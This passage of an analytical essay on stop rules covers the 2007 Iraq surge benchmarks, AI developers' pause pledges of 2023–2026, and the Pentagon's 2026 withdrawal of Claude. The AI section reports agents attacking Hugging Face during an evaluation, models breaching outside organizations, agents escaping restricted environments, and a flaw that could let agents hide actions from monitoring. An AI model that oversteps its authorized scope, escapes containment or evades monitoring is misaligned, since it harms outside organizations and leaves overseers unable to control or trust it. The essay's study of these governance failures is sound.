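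GAO would have given partial credit for "clear and reliable evidence" of less sectarian violence, so it scored uncertain data the same way as unfavorable data. That is reasonable for an auditor checking a claim of success, but more dangerous in a stop rule, which would end a project with noisy results as surely as a failing one.

The progress standard had the opposite weakness, since officials could raise a score before Iraq had done what the benchmark required. One benchmark called for a law to reform de-Ba'athification, the policy that had removed members of Saddam's party from public jobs. On 4 September GAO rated it not met. Ten days later, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on the Iraq Benchmark Assessment Report* (2007) raised the administration's rating from unsatisfactory to satisfactory, bringing its total of satisfactory ratings to nine. Iraqi leaders had announced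 in late August that they agreed on the reform, but their parliament had not passed a law.

### The Jones commission on the army and police

James Jones, a retired Marine general, led the commission on Iraq's security forces. Its 20 members, mostly retired officers and police chiefs, spent 20 days in Iraq over three trips. Some were judging work they had been involved in. One had set up NATO's training mission in Iraq, and another had led an American police advisory mission there from 2004 to 2006.

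The Independent Commission on the Security Forces of Iraq (2007) called the Interior Ministry, which runs the police, "a ministry in name only". It found that militias and insurgents had infiltrated the local police, and that the National Police was "not viable in its current form". It wanted the National Police "disbanded and reorganized", as quoted in USIP's *Fixing the Interior Ministry and Police in Iraq*.

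They rated the army more highly. It was growing larger and more skilled, and could take over more of the daily fighting. But it depended on the Americans and their allies for air support, intelligence and supplies, and an adequate supply system was at least two years away. Officers also complained of a second chain of command, through which the prime minister, Nuri al-Maliki, appeared to send orders directly to units in the field.

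The commission concluded that Iraq's forces would not be able to operate independently within the next 12 to 18 months. Cloud (2007) pointed out in *Panel Sees More Than a Year* that American officials had kept pushing back the expected date for this. An intelligence estimate in February had put it at least a year away, and since 2005 commanders had been predicting that Iraqi forces would soon take the lead in parts of the country. A stop rule could have caught this pattern, in which a nearly finished project always needs one more year, by requiring officials to publish each forecast beside the earlier ones.

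Jones and his colleagues also examined the coalition's existing rule for handing a province over to Iraqi control once it met standard criteria. Seven of the 18 provinces had passed, but the commissioners could not confirm that anyone had applied the criteria uniformly. The three transferred provinces in the Kurdish north were stable, while the four in the south suffered from militia violence. Because the criteria didn't suit such a varied country, the commissioners recommended a policy of transferring every province by default, with continuing support.

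They did not extend this reasoning to American troops. They wanted a smaller US presence that looked less like an occupation, but did not want Congress to set a withdrawal deadline, according to Agence France-Presse's *US report calls for troop cuts in Iraq* (2007).

### What happened after September

General David Petraeus, the US commander, and Ryan Crocker, the ambassador, testified to Congress on 10 September. Bush then announced that the number of combat brigades would fall from 20 to 15 by July 2008, which would reverse the surge. US troop numbers peaked at about 170,000 that autumn. In December Congress approved another $70 billion for Iraq and Afghanistan without setting a withdrawal date.

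Violence fell much further than GAO's figures had suggested. About 900 American troops died in Iraq in 2007 and a little over 300 in 2008, and Iraqi civilian deaths fell by more than half. Parliament passed some of the missing legislation, with a de-Ba'athification law in January 2008 and an amnesty law in February, but it never passed the oil law.

In November 2008 the US and Iraqi governments signed an agreement under which all US forces would leave by the end of 2011, and they did. Bush had vetoed a fixed withdrawal date in 2007 but accepted one eighteen months later, when Iraq was calmer and its government wanted one.

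### Did the benchmarks change anything?

Critics can point out that Iraq failed most of the benchmarks and that neither the strategy nor the funding changed as a result. The president judged his own strategy, waived the penalty and went ahead with the troop levels he and his commanders preferred. On this view the benchmarks may even have helped him, because they let members of Congress who were uneasy about the war vote to fund it while appearing to set limits.

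The benchmarks had some effect on the debate. By July several Republicans had broken with the president, and WUNC (2007) reported that a document intended as a preliminary check had taken on greater political weight. Bush had to publicly defend a score of eight out of 18. In September, GAO's report gave members of Congress an assessment that the White House had not written. It was the first of three reports that month, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Report Says Iraqis Haven't Met Most Benchmarks* (2007). The dates also set September as the time for a decision, whereas ministers in 1917 had been able to put theirs off.

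It is harder to tell whether the benchmarks put useful pressure on Iraqi leaders. Supporters hoped that the threat of losing American help would push them to compromise. The White House argued that the threat made compromise less likely, because politicians who feared an American withdrawal were hedging and found the most difficult deals even harder to close. Both effects are plausible, since a leader could put off concessions if he expected the Americans to stay but might want to keep his militia if he expected them to leave. The late-August accord could have been a response to the approaching deadline, but Iraqi leaders had made such commitments before and failed to meet them.

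The deadline could also have influenced the enemy. White House officials predicted that al-Qaeda in Iraq would step up its attacks as September approached, to turn American opinion against the war. Benchmarks that depend on a parliament passing laws are harder for an armed group to manipulate than monthly attack figures, which is one argument for the kind of benchmark Congress chose.

### Measuring the wrong thing

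Defenders of the surge argue that a strict rule would have ended it as it began to succeed. If the law had required withdrawal unless Iraq met half of its benchmarks by September, the troops would have started to leave just as violence was falling. In July the White House had already called most of the political benchmarks "lagging indicators", meaning that they would improve only after the strategy had worked. The benchmarks also left out some of the best news. In Anbar, a mostly Sunni province in the west, tribes had turned against al-Qaeda and attacks were at a two-year low. The testimony version of GAO's *Securing, Stabilizing, and Rebuilding Iraq*, which presented the benchmark scores to Congress, acknowledged the progress there.

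A lagging measure provides little information early on. Suppose an observer gave the surge a 40% chance of working. If laws take more than eight months to follow security, most would be missing in September in, say, 80% of cases where the surge was working and 95% where it was not. The missing laws should then lower the observer's estimate only to 36%. Suppose also that attacks would have fallen by September in 70% of cases where the surge was working and 20% where it was not. A fall in attacks would raise the estimate to 70%, and no fall would cut it to 20%. A stop rule tied to the laws would end the surge on almost no evidence, so attacks would be a better basis for the rule.

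The defenders' argument is limited because lower violence does not prove that the extra troops caused it. The Anbar tribes had begun to turn against al-Qaeda in Iraq before the surge, the largest Shia militia declared a ceasefire at the end of August 2007, and in parts of Baghdad the killing had already driven Sunni and Shia into separate neighbourhoods. Researchers still disagree about how much each factor contributed. A withdrawal beginning in September might have undone the gains or left many of them in place.

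The benchmarks also measured problems that mattered later. Three concerned political interference in the army, biased enforcement of the law and false accusations against officers, and in 2007 both the White House and GAO gave Iraq failing scores on all three. In June 2014 Iraqi units collapsed at Mosul before a much smaller force from Islamic State, the successor to al-Qaeda in Iraq. Many analysts partly blamed Maliki for promoting loyal officers over capable ones. Attack figures from 2008 would not have shown this weakness.

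A measure fixed early reflects what people believed mattered before the fighting showed them otherwise, and some of the Iraq benchmarks predated the strategy they were supposed to judge. If the measure is left open, the sponsor can pick whatever has improved. In July 2007 the White House could point to progress in Anbar, but if Anbar had gone badly and parliament had passed the oil law, it could have pointed to the law instead. A change of measure partway through also caused problems for the CAPRICORN heart trial, though its investigators had no obvious wish to hide a failure.

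Congress could have done better with what it knew in May 2007. Bush had said the surge would bring security first and political agreement afterwards. A law that followed this order would have assessed attacks on civilians in the autumn of 2007 and the main Iraqi legislation a year later. The surge would probably have passed the first test, though not by GAO's count in August. The second would have been closer, since several of the laws were in place but the oil law was not. Congress would then have been asking whether the Iraqi government was using the calm it had been given, which is what the benchmarks were originally meant to establish.

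No such sequence would have included the Anbar tribes, since few people in Washington had foreseen what they would do. A rule needs a way to add measures when such surprises occur, and the sponsor should not control it. GAO was a reasonable candidate to choose the new measures. It had already recommended that officials report broader measures of the population's safety, and it had resisted the Pentagon when it found the data unclear. If GAO had chosen any new measure before seeing the next months' figures, and kept reporting the old scores alongside it, members of Congress could have recognized the change in Anbar without relying on the administration's interpretation.

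## AI developers' promises to pause, 2023 to 2026

The companies that build the most capable AI models have written their own stop rules, whereas Congress set the Iraq benchmarks for a war the president was running. In September 2023 Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon withdrew in 2026, promised to pause if its models became dangerous before it had the safeguards to control them. It dropped the promise in February 2026. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic and its rival OpenAI had each halted some of their most advanced work anyway, mostly because AI systems had got out of the environments meant to contain them.

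### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment is a stop rule for an AI model that doesn't exist yet. The developer names a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving someone real help in building a biological weapon, and the safeguards such a model would need. If a model reaches the capability before the safeguards are ready, the developer stops training or releasing it until they are.

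Anthropic (2023) based its first Responsible Scaling Policy on "AI safety levels", loosely modelled on those laboratories use for dangerous germs. It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to meet the safety requirements. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, calls this promise perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

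Anthropic's rule was fairly exact. It put the company's existing models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if, for example, it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing whether it could gather resources and survive on its own. Anthropic would test for this every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as computing power. It aimed for the tests to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model would become dangerous at 60 units, the test would trigger at 10. A model that did not trigger the test at 9 units would be tested again by 36, well short of 60.

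Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. But it ran the tests itself, and if it decided a test had been too cautious, it could write a new one and resume training once its board had approved the change. In the study by Boulding and colleagues, executives who wrote their own stop rules did little better than those who had no rule.

### What happens when a rival moves first

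The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only after consulting governments. Otherwise, a footnote ruled out using competitors as an excuse, because the fact that other companies' models might pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

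Anthropic widened this exception in October 2024. Under version 2 of its policy, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI. The other developer no longer had to be a rogue state. The same revision replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the thresholds, on the grounds that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. This may well be true, but the change also replaced a number that outsiders could check with an argument that the company would judge.

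OpenAI's rule has two main levels. As The Decoder explains, a model with High capability needs safeguards before release, while one with Critical capability needs them during development. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group makes recommendations, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. The clause makes sense when attackers can get the same help from another company's model, because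 a safeguard then achieves less. But if every developer has such a clause, the least careful company sets the standard for the rest.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. The company kept its existing safeguards but turned many of the stricter ones into recommendations for the whole industry, which it would not promise to follow alone. It still promised to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. This promise applied only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model could show that the risk was contained. The policy contains no promise to delay in the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

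Anthropic argued mainly that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead".

In a post on the same day, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for one company to put in place alone. The post cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state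 hackers was "currently not possible".

Ambiguous evidence is a problem for any stop rule, but it justifies dropping the pledge less than competition does, because a company can decide in advance to treat an unclear result as a breach. Anthropic in effect did this in May 2025, when it activated its level 3 safeguards as a precaution. But the unclear evidence was not enough to persuade other companies and governments to act as well.

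Williams and Freund report that another reason for the change was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold reached, since doing so could force an expensive pause. They worry that without the pledge the company is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown governments that a developer took the danger seriously, but a report admitting high risk, published alongside a release, will not have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own rules without offering anything in return.

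They nevertheless became more positive overall. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer openness about this to a promise it would not keep. They value its new Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months. However, outside review is compulsory only when a report covers highly capable models and is heavily redacted. Anthropic also has a sort of waiver, under which its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body, must approve the report if the company proceeds largely because rivals already create similar risks.

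Their argument underrates what the old pledge achieved without a pause. Anthropic says the policy made it build stronger safeguards, because it could not have released some models without them. The new safety goals are public but not binding, so falling behind on them no longer delays a release. Anthropic also rewrote the rule before the most demanding thresholds applied, as a sponsor might lower a target that she expects to miss. It did so openly, and had issued four more versions of the policy by 8 July, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4.

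### The pauses of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

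On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached real organizations during badly configured evaluations. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments.

The table sets out what triggered each decision. In every case the company made the decision itself.

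| What stopped | Trigger | Written criterion or judgement? | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training of models for release | Attack on Hugging Face | Judgement after an incident | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's internal work on its Astra model under weaker controls | Possible Critical cyber capability | Written criterion | Until the work met stronger controls |
| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and riskier training | Breaches of outside organizations | Judgement after an incident | Several weeks |
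| OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models | An agent reached the internet | Judgement after an incident | 11 days |
| Public release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | Judgement of test results | Open-ended when reported |

The work on Astra comes closest to an if-then commitment in practice. On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical capability and paused internal work that didn't meet stronger controls, as Reuters reported at the time. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began a limited release two days later. The rule made the company strengthen its safeguards, as intended, but OpenAI itself decided when they were strong enough.

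The September pause began when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They succeeded by several routes, using some previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October, The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported.

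Outsiders learned the details three weeks later. On 22 October METR and another safety organization, Redwood Research, reported separate weaknesses found in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, and Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release. This decision is more encouraging than the others in one respect, because OpenAI acted before the public had the model.

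These pauses show that developers will stop for a while without a pledge, but not that they would accept the kind of pause Anthropic promised in 2023, which could have lasted until somebody invented the missing safeguard. Here, companies could repair a network in days or weeks and resume. The trigger was also unusually clear, since nobody disputes that a model should not be inside another organization's computers. Incidents like these may therefore be better stopping criteria than estimates of a model's biological skill, though a rule that waits for an incident lets some harm happen first.

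### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Until recently, outsiders had often tested only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator that wants this access, but its argument holds because a test of a finished model cannot reveal what earlier versions did during training.

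Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. The two companies already run a joint business group, and Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. It also said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic financially, but it has a reason to stay on good terms with a partner.

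OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports on whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may remove confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and set its own priorities within that run.

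Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Access also depends on whether staff feel free to talk to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn, and two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says it dismissed the employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information.

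The evaluators can only advise, like a clinical trial's monitoring committee, but no regulator backs them, so a developer that ignored them would face mainly bad publicity. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if findings have little influence on decisions. To give the findings more influence, a developer could state beforehand which ones would stop a training run and who outside the company must agree before it restarts.

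### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of the board review the results.

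President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance services and might gain from stricter rules about who can do that work, but the question matters when a company chooses and pays its own reviewer.

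CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the signatories met officials again on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. They are to hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to have held the first meeting of each board committee. These deadlines are for setting up the reviews, and the four commitments do not include a threshold at which a company must stop.

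### Competition and war as pressures to continue

A developer that stops alone can lose ground to a rival that continues, much as an army can when it halts an attack. Suppose two developers each have a model whose safeguards are not ready. If both wait, each gets a payoff of 8. If only one waits, it gets 2 and the other gets 12. If both release their models, accidents become more likely and each gets 5. Each does better by releasing whatever the other does, so both release and get 5, though both would have got 8 by waiting.

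Each developer could promise to wait as long as the other waits, but it would need to know whether the other was keeping its promise. Anthropic concedes in version 3.0 that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions for delay apply. The evaluator METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and could confirm to each company that the other had stopped, if its confidentiality terms allowed it.

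In other ways a commercial race should be easier to stop than a war. An army that halts may be attacked the same day, while a developer that pauses training can keep selling its existing models, as Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed. OpenAI lost 11 days of training and stayed in business, although a year's pause might have been more damaging.

American developers also share a government that could impose the same stop rule on all of them, whereas nobody can impose one on two states at war. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic sees the problem as one of collective action, it should press harder for such regulation. A national law would not bind foreign developers, and competition between states would bring back some of the pressures of war.

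AI developers have a reason to want their rivals' safeguards to work. If a rival's model causes a disaster, a developer may gain customers, but it could also face public distrust and emergency regulation for something it didn't do. Enemies in war seldom have such a reason, because an army usually benefits when the other side's weapons fail.

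## The Pentagon's withdrawal of Claude during the Iran war in 2026

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to stop using a model it had bought from Anthropic, one of the AI developers that paused their own work that year. On 27 February the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove the model, Claude, from its systems. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the military reportedly used Claude in the campaign. On 5 October, more than seven months after the order, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude.

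The Pentagon ordered the withdrawal because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because Claude had failed, so the case can't show whether a government at war would act on evidence that an AI system was unreliable or was working against its users. It does test whether a state can abandon a course of action in wartime once its leaders have decided to. The Secretary of Defense gave the order in public, with a date, whereas in 1917 the ministers who doubted the Flanders offensive never ordered Haig to stop. Withdrawal would probably take longer if senior officials wanted to keep the system. It might go faster if the government had found a dangerous fault, because commanders would then have a reason to accept the disruption.

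### The contract dispute

Claude was the first commercial large language model that the government authorized for classified networks, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

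Most details of the dispute come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for general use. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet be trusted to run autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

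The Pentagon replied that the uses Anthropic feared were already illegal. If so, the two bans would hardly have restricted it, and the disagreement was mostly about who would decide a borderline case. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which the press identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

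On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said the Pentagon had many other suppliers to choose from. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would either declare the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

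### Six months' notice, and a war the next day

On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and agencies like it six months. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk label and said Anthropic would keep supplying the Pentagon during the transition. The Pentagon needed Anthropic's cooperation to withdraw, and Trump threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help.

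The attack on Iran began on 28 February. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported that the military was using Claude in the war, mainly to sift and summarize large numbers of intelligence reports. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day, with a human still involved. That figure covers the whole campaign, so it doesn't show how much of the work Claude did.

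According to the BBC, much of this use ran through the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organizing intelligence, which the company Palantir operates. Analysts used Maven to sort satellite images and drone footage, then fed the data into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials also used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors.

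Civilian agencies stopped using Claude much faster than the Pentagon did. The government's personnel office blocked it on 27 February, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. Many of these agencies could just switch off access, but at the Pentagon Claude was part of a larger system that people were using to fight.

### The designation and its moving deadline

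Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memorandum by Michael. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, the Pentagon was still negotiating to keep the company. Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and wrote that they were "very close here".

The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, put Hegseth's post into effect with a memo on 6 March. She told commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, including from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence, and told contractors to stop using them on defence work. On 2 April she issued a second memo, which Breaking Defense obtained. Its article *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the two memos had almost identical wording, but the 180 days now ran from 2 April.

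| Order | Date | Removal due |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's public post | 27 February | 27 August |
| Davies's first memo | 6 March | 2 September |
| Davies's second memo | 2 April | 29 September |
| Air Force Research Laboratory's notice to its contractors | 9 July | 1 September |

The Pentagon missed the August date that Hegseth had announced, but it had already replaced that date in its internal orders. The second memo also dropped the phrase "unacceptable supply chain risk". A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, had ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, which may explain the new memo and its wording. Reissuing the order gave everyone 27 more days without requiring anyone to justify the extension. The Pentagon used to avoid Nunn-McCurdy breaches in a similar way, by revising the estimate from which Congress measured cost growth.

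The first memo also allowed exemptions, which only Davies could grant. A unit that wanted one had to submit a plan for managing the risk. Exemptions were for "rare and extraordinary circumstances", and only for critical national security work with "no viable alternative", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). These terms were strict, and it was sensible to put one named official in charge of them. But a unit that had relied on Claude alone could meet the last condition because it had never prepared a substitute. No exemption has become public.

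The phase-out also had a gap. The National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's new model Mythos around April, according to news reports cited in Lin's order. Mythos is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. One of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon employees used Claude tools, including Mythos, throughout the dispute. Michael argued in May that Mythos was a separate matter that the whole government was handling. He may have been right, but it is hard to enforce a ban on a supplier when officials want its next product.

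### Was Claude already out of Maven?

On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month. A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's ban on 25 September. On 5 October, after the BBC asked about continuing use, an official said the Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". MeriTalk received the same statement.

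But the BBC's sources said the Pentagon had still been using Claude the week before the statement, for research, analysis and intelligence gathering and in military operations against Iran. The sources included former defence officials and contractors who had worked closely with the Pentagon on AI, and several spoke anonymously.

The two accounts can both be true. By Michael's account, a tenth of the work was unfinished on 10 September, and the use of Claude in late September could have been in that tenth, outside Maven. The BBC's sources said that Claude was part of Maven, but the BBC does not report them saying that Maven still ran Claude in late September. Some of the sources may also have known about only one part of the department. Michael never said what he was counting. If nine of every ten systems had moved but the tenth handled half of the intelligence work, his 90% figure would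 be accurate but misleading.

The explanation for the delay depends on which account is right. If Maven switched in early summer, as Michael's remark suggests, its complexity can't explain why the Pentagon finished only in October, and the remaining delay would have come from smaller systems and contractors. If Maven was still using Claude in late September, the official account was wrong about the Pentagon's most important system.

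Outsiders cannot settle this. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and written the case for the designation, so he was reporting on the success of a withdrawal he had sponsored. Nobody outside the Pentagon is known to have checked his figure. The Pentagon's own deadline allowed Claude to be used until 29 September, and any later use would have needed an exemption.

### What slowed the exit

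Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that Claude's deep integration into Maven would have made quick removal difficult. To replace a model in such a system, engineers have to connect the new one to the same data and tools, then check everything that relies on the form of the old model's answers. If Claude summarized a report and another program used the summary to sort possible targets, a new model that wrote slightly different summaries could change which targets an analyst saw first.

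A replacement for Claude also has to pass the Pentagon's checks. According to Lin's order, the Pentagon and the cloud companies that host Claude test each new version before anyone uses it in operations, comparing its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic needed 18 months of vetting to get its top-secret clearance. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May, two months into the phase-out, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight other technology companies, including Google and xAI, in classified systems. Testing and installation still had to follow. Officials haven't said how long the checks took, so any estimate of how much they added to the delay would be a guess.

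Users also had to adapt, because analysts who have learned where one model tends to go wrong must learn this again for the next. A former senior official told the BBC there had been concern about moving from Anthropic to OpenAI and other tools. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. That suggests retraining was not a large obstacle, though he had an interest in saying so. Neither side has published figures on errors or lost time during the change.

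Passing the order down the chain of command took some of the time. The Air Force issued its own order, less than a page long, on 21 May, seven weeks after Davies's second memo. The Air Force Research Laboratory's notice of 9 July gave contractors about three weeks to report every use of Anthropic's products and under eight weeks to remove them, though some contractors had heard earlier. Breaking Defense pointed out that a contractor may not know which of its programs rely on Claude, because software companies build on one another's products. The lawsuits also gave contractors a reason to wait, since a ruling for Anthropic could have forced them to undo the removal.

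### Relying on one model

Michael said that one of the Pentagon's mistakes, made before the dispute, was relying on a single model, because any supplier could fall behind its rivals. In March Anthropic was still the only AI company whose models were running on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News. Four companies had received contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025, so the Pentagon did have other suppliers, as Hegseth had told Amodei, but none was ready to take over the classified work.

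This kind of dependence makes it more damaging to stop using a model, especially in war. Suppose that going without the model would do an army 10 units of harm a month in wartime and 2 in peacetime, that preparing a replacement takes six months, and that each month of continued use carries a risk equivalent to 4 units. In peacetime the army should switch the model off at once, because six months without it would do 12 units of harm, while six more months of use would carry a risk of 24. In wartime six months without it would do 60 units of harm, which is more than the risk of 24, so the army should keep using the model while it prepares the replacement.

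If a second model could take over within a month, the wartime choice would be between a loss of 10 and a risk of 4. The army would still keep the old model during the changeover, but would bear its risk for one month instead of six. The second model would have to be ready before the dispute or fault appeared, because a replacement contracted afterwards would still take six months.

The Pentagon's stated reason for leaving was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, as Michael's memo warned. If Hegseth had thought this likely, allowing six more months of use during a war would have been a strange choice. He may have thought the danger real but smaller than the harm of losing Claude, or he may mainly have wanted to punish the company, as Lin later concluded.

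### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. One, from 2010, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system. The other, from 2018, covers supply chain risks more broadly, and Congress assigned challenges under it to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

That court refused in April to suspend the ban while it considered the case. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the judges weighed a financial loss to one company against courts managing how the military gets AI "during an active military conflict". They reasoned that a suspension would make the military prolong its dealings with a supplier it didn't want. Yet the Pentagon was already prolonging them for its own convenience, a contradiction Anthropic had pointed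 out, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges argued more convincingly that the Pentagon should decide how long a wartime transition lasts, since a court can't easily judge what commanders need.

On 27 August, the day the original deadline expired, Lin ruled that the designation under the 2010 law was illegal. She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and Anthropic had shown that it could not reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Lin added that the Pentagon could choose its supplier, so her ruling did not require it to keep Claude.

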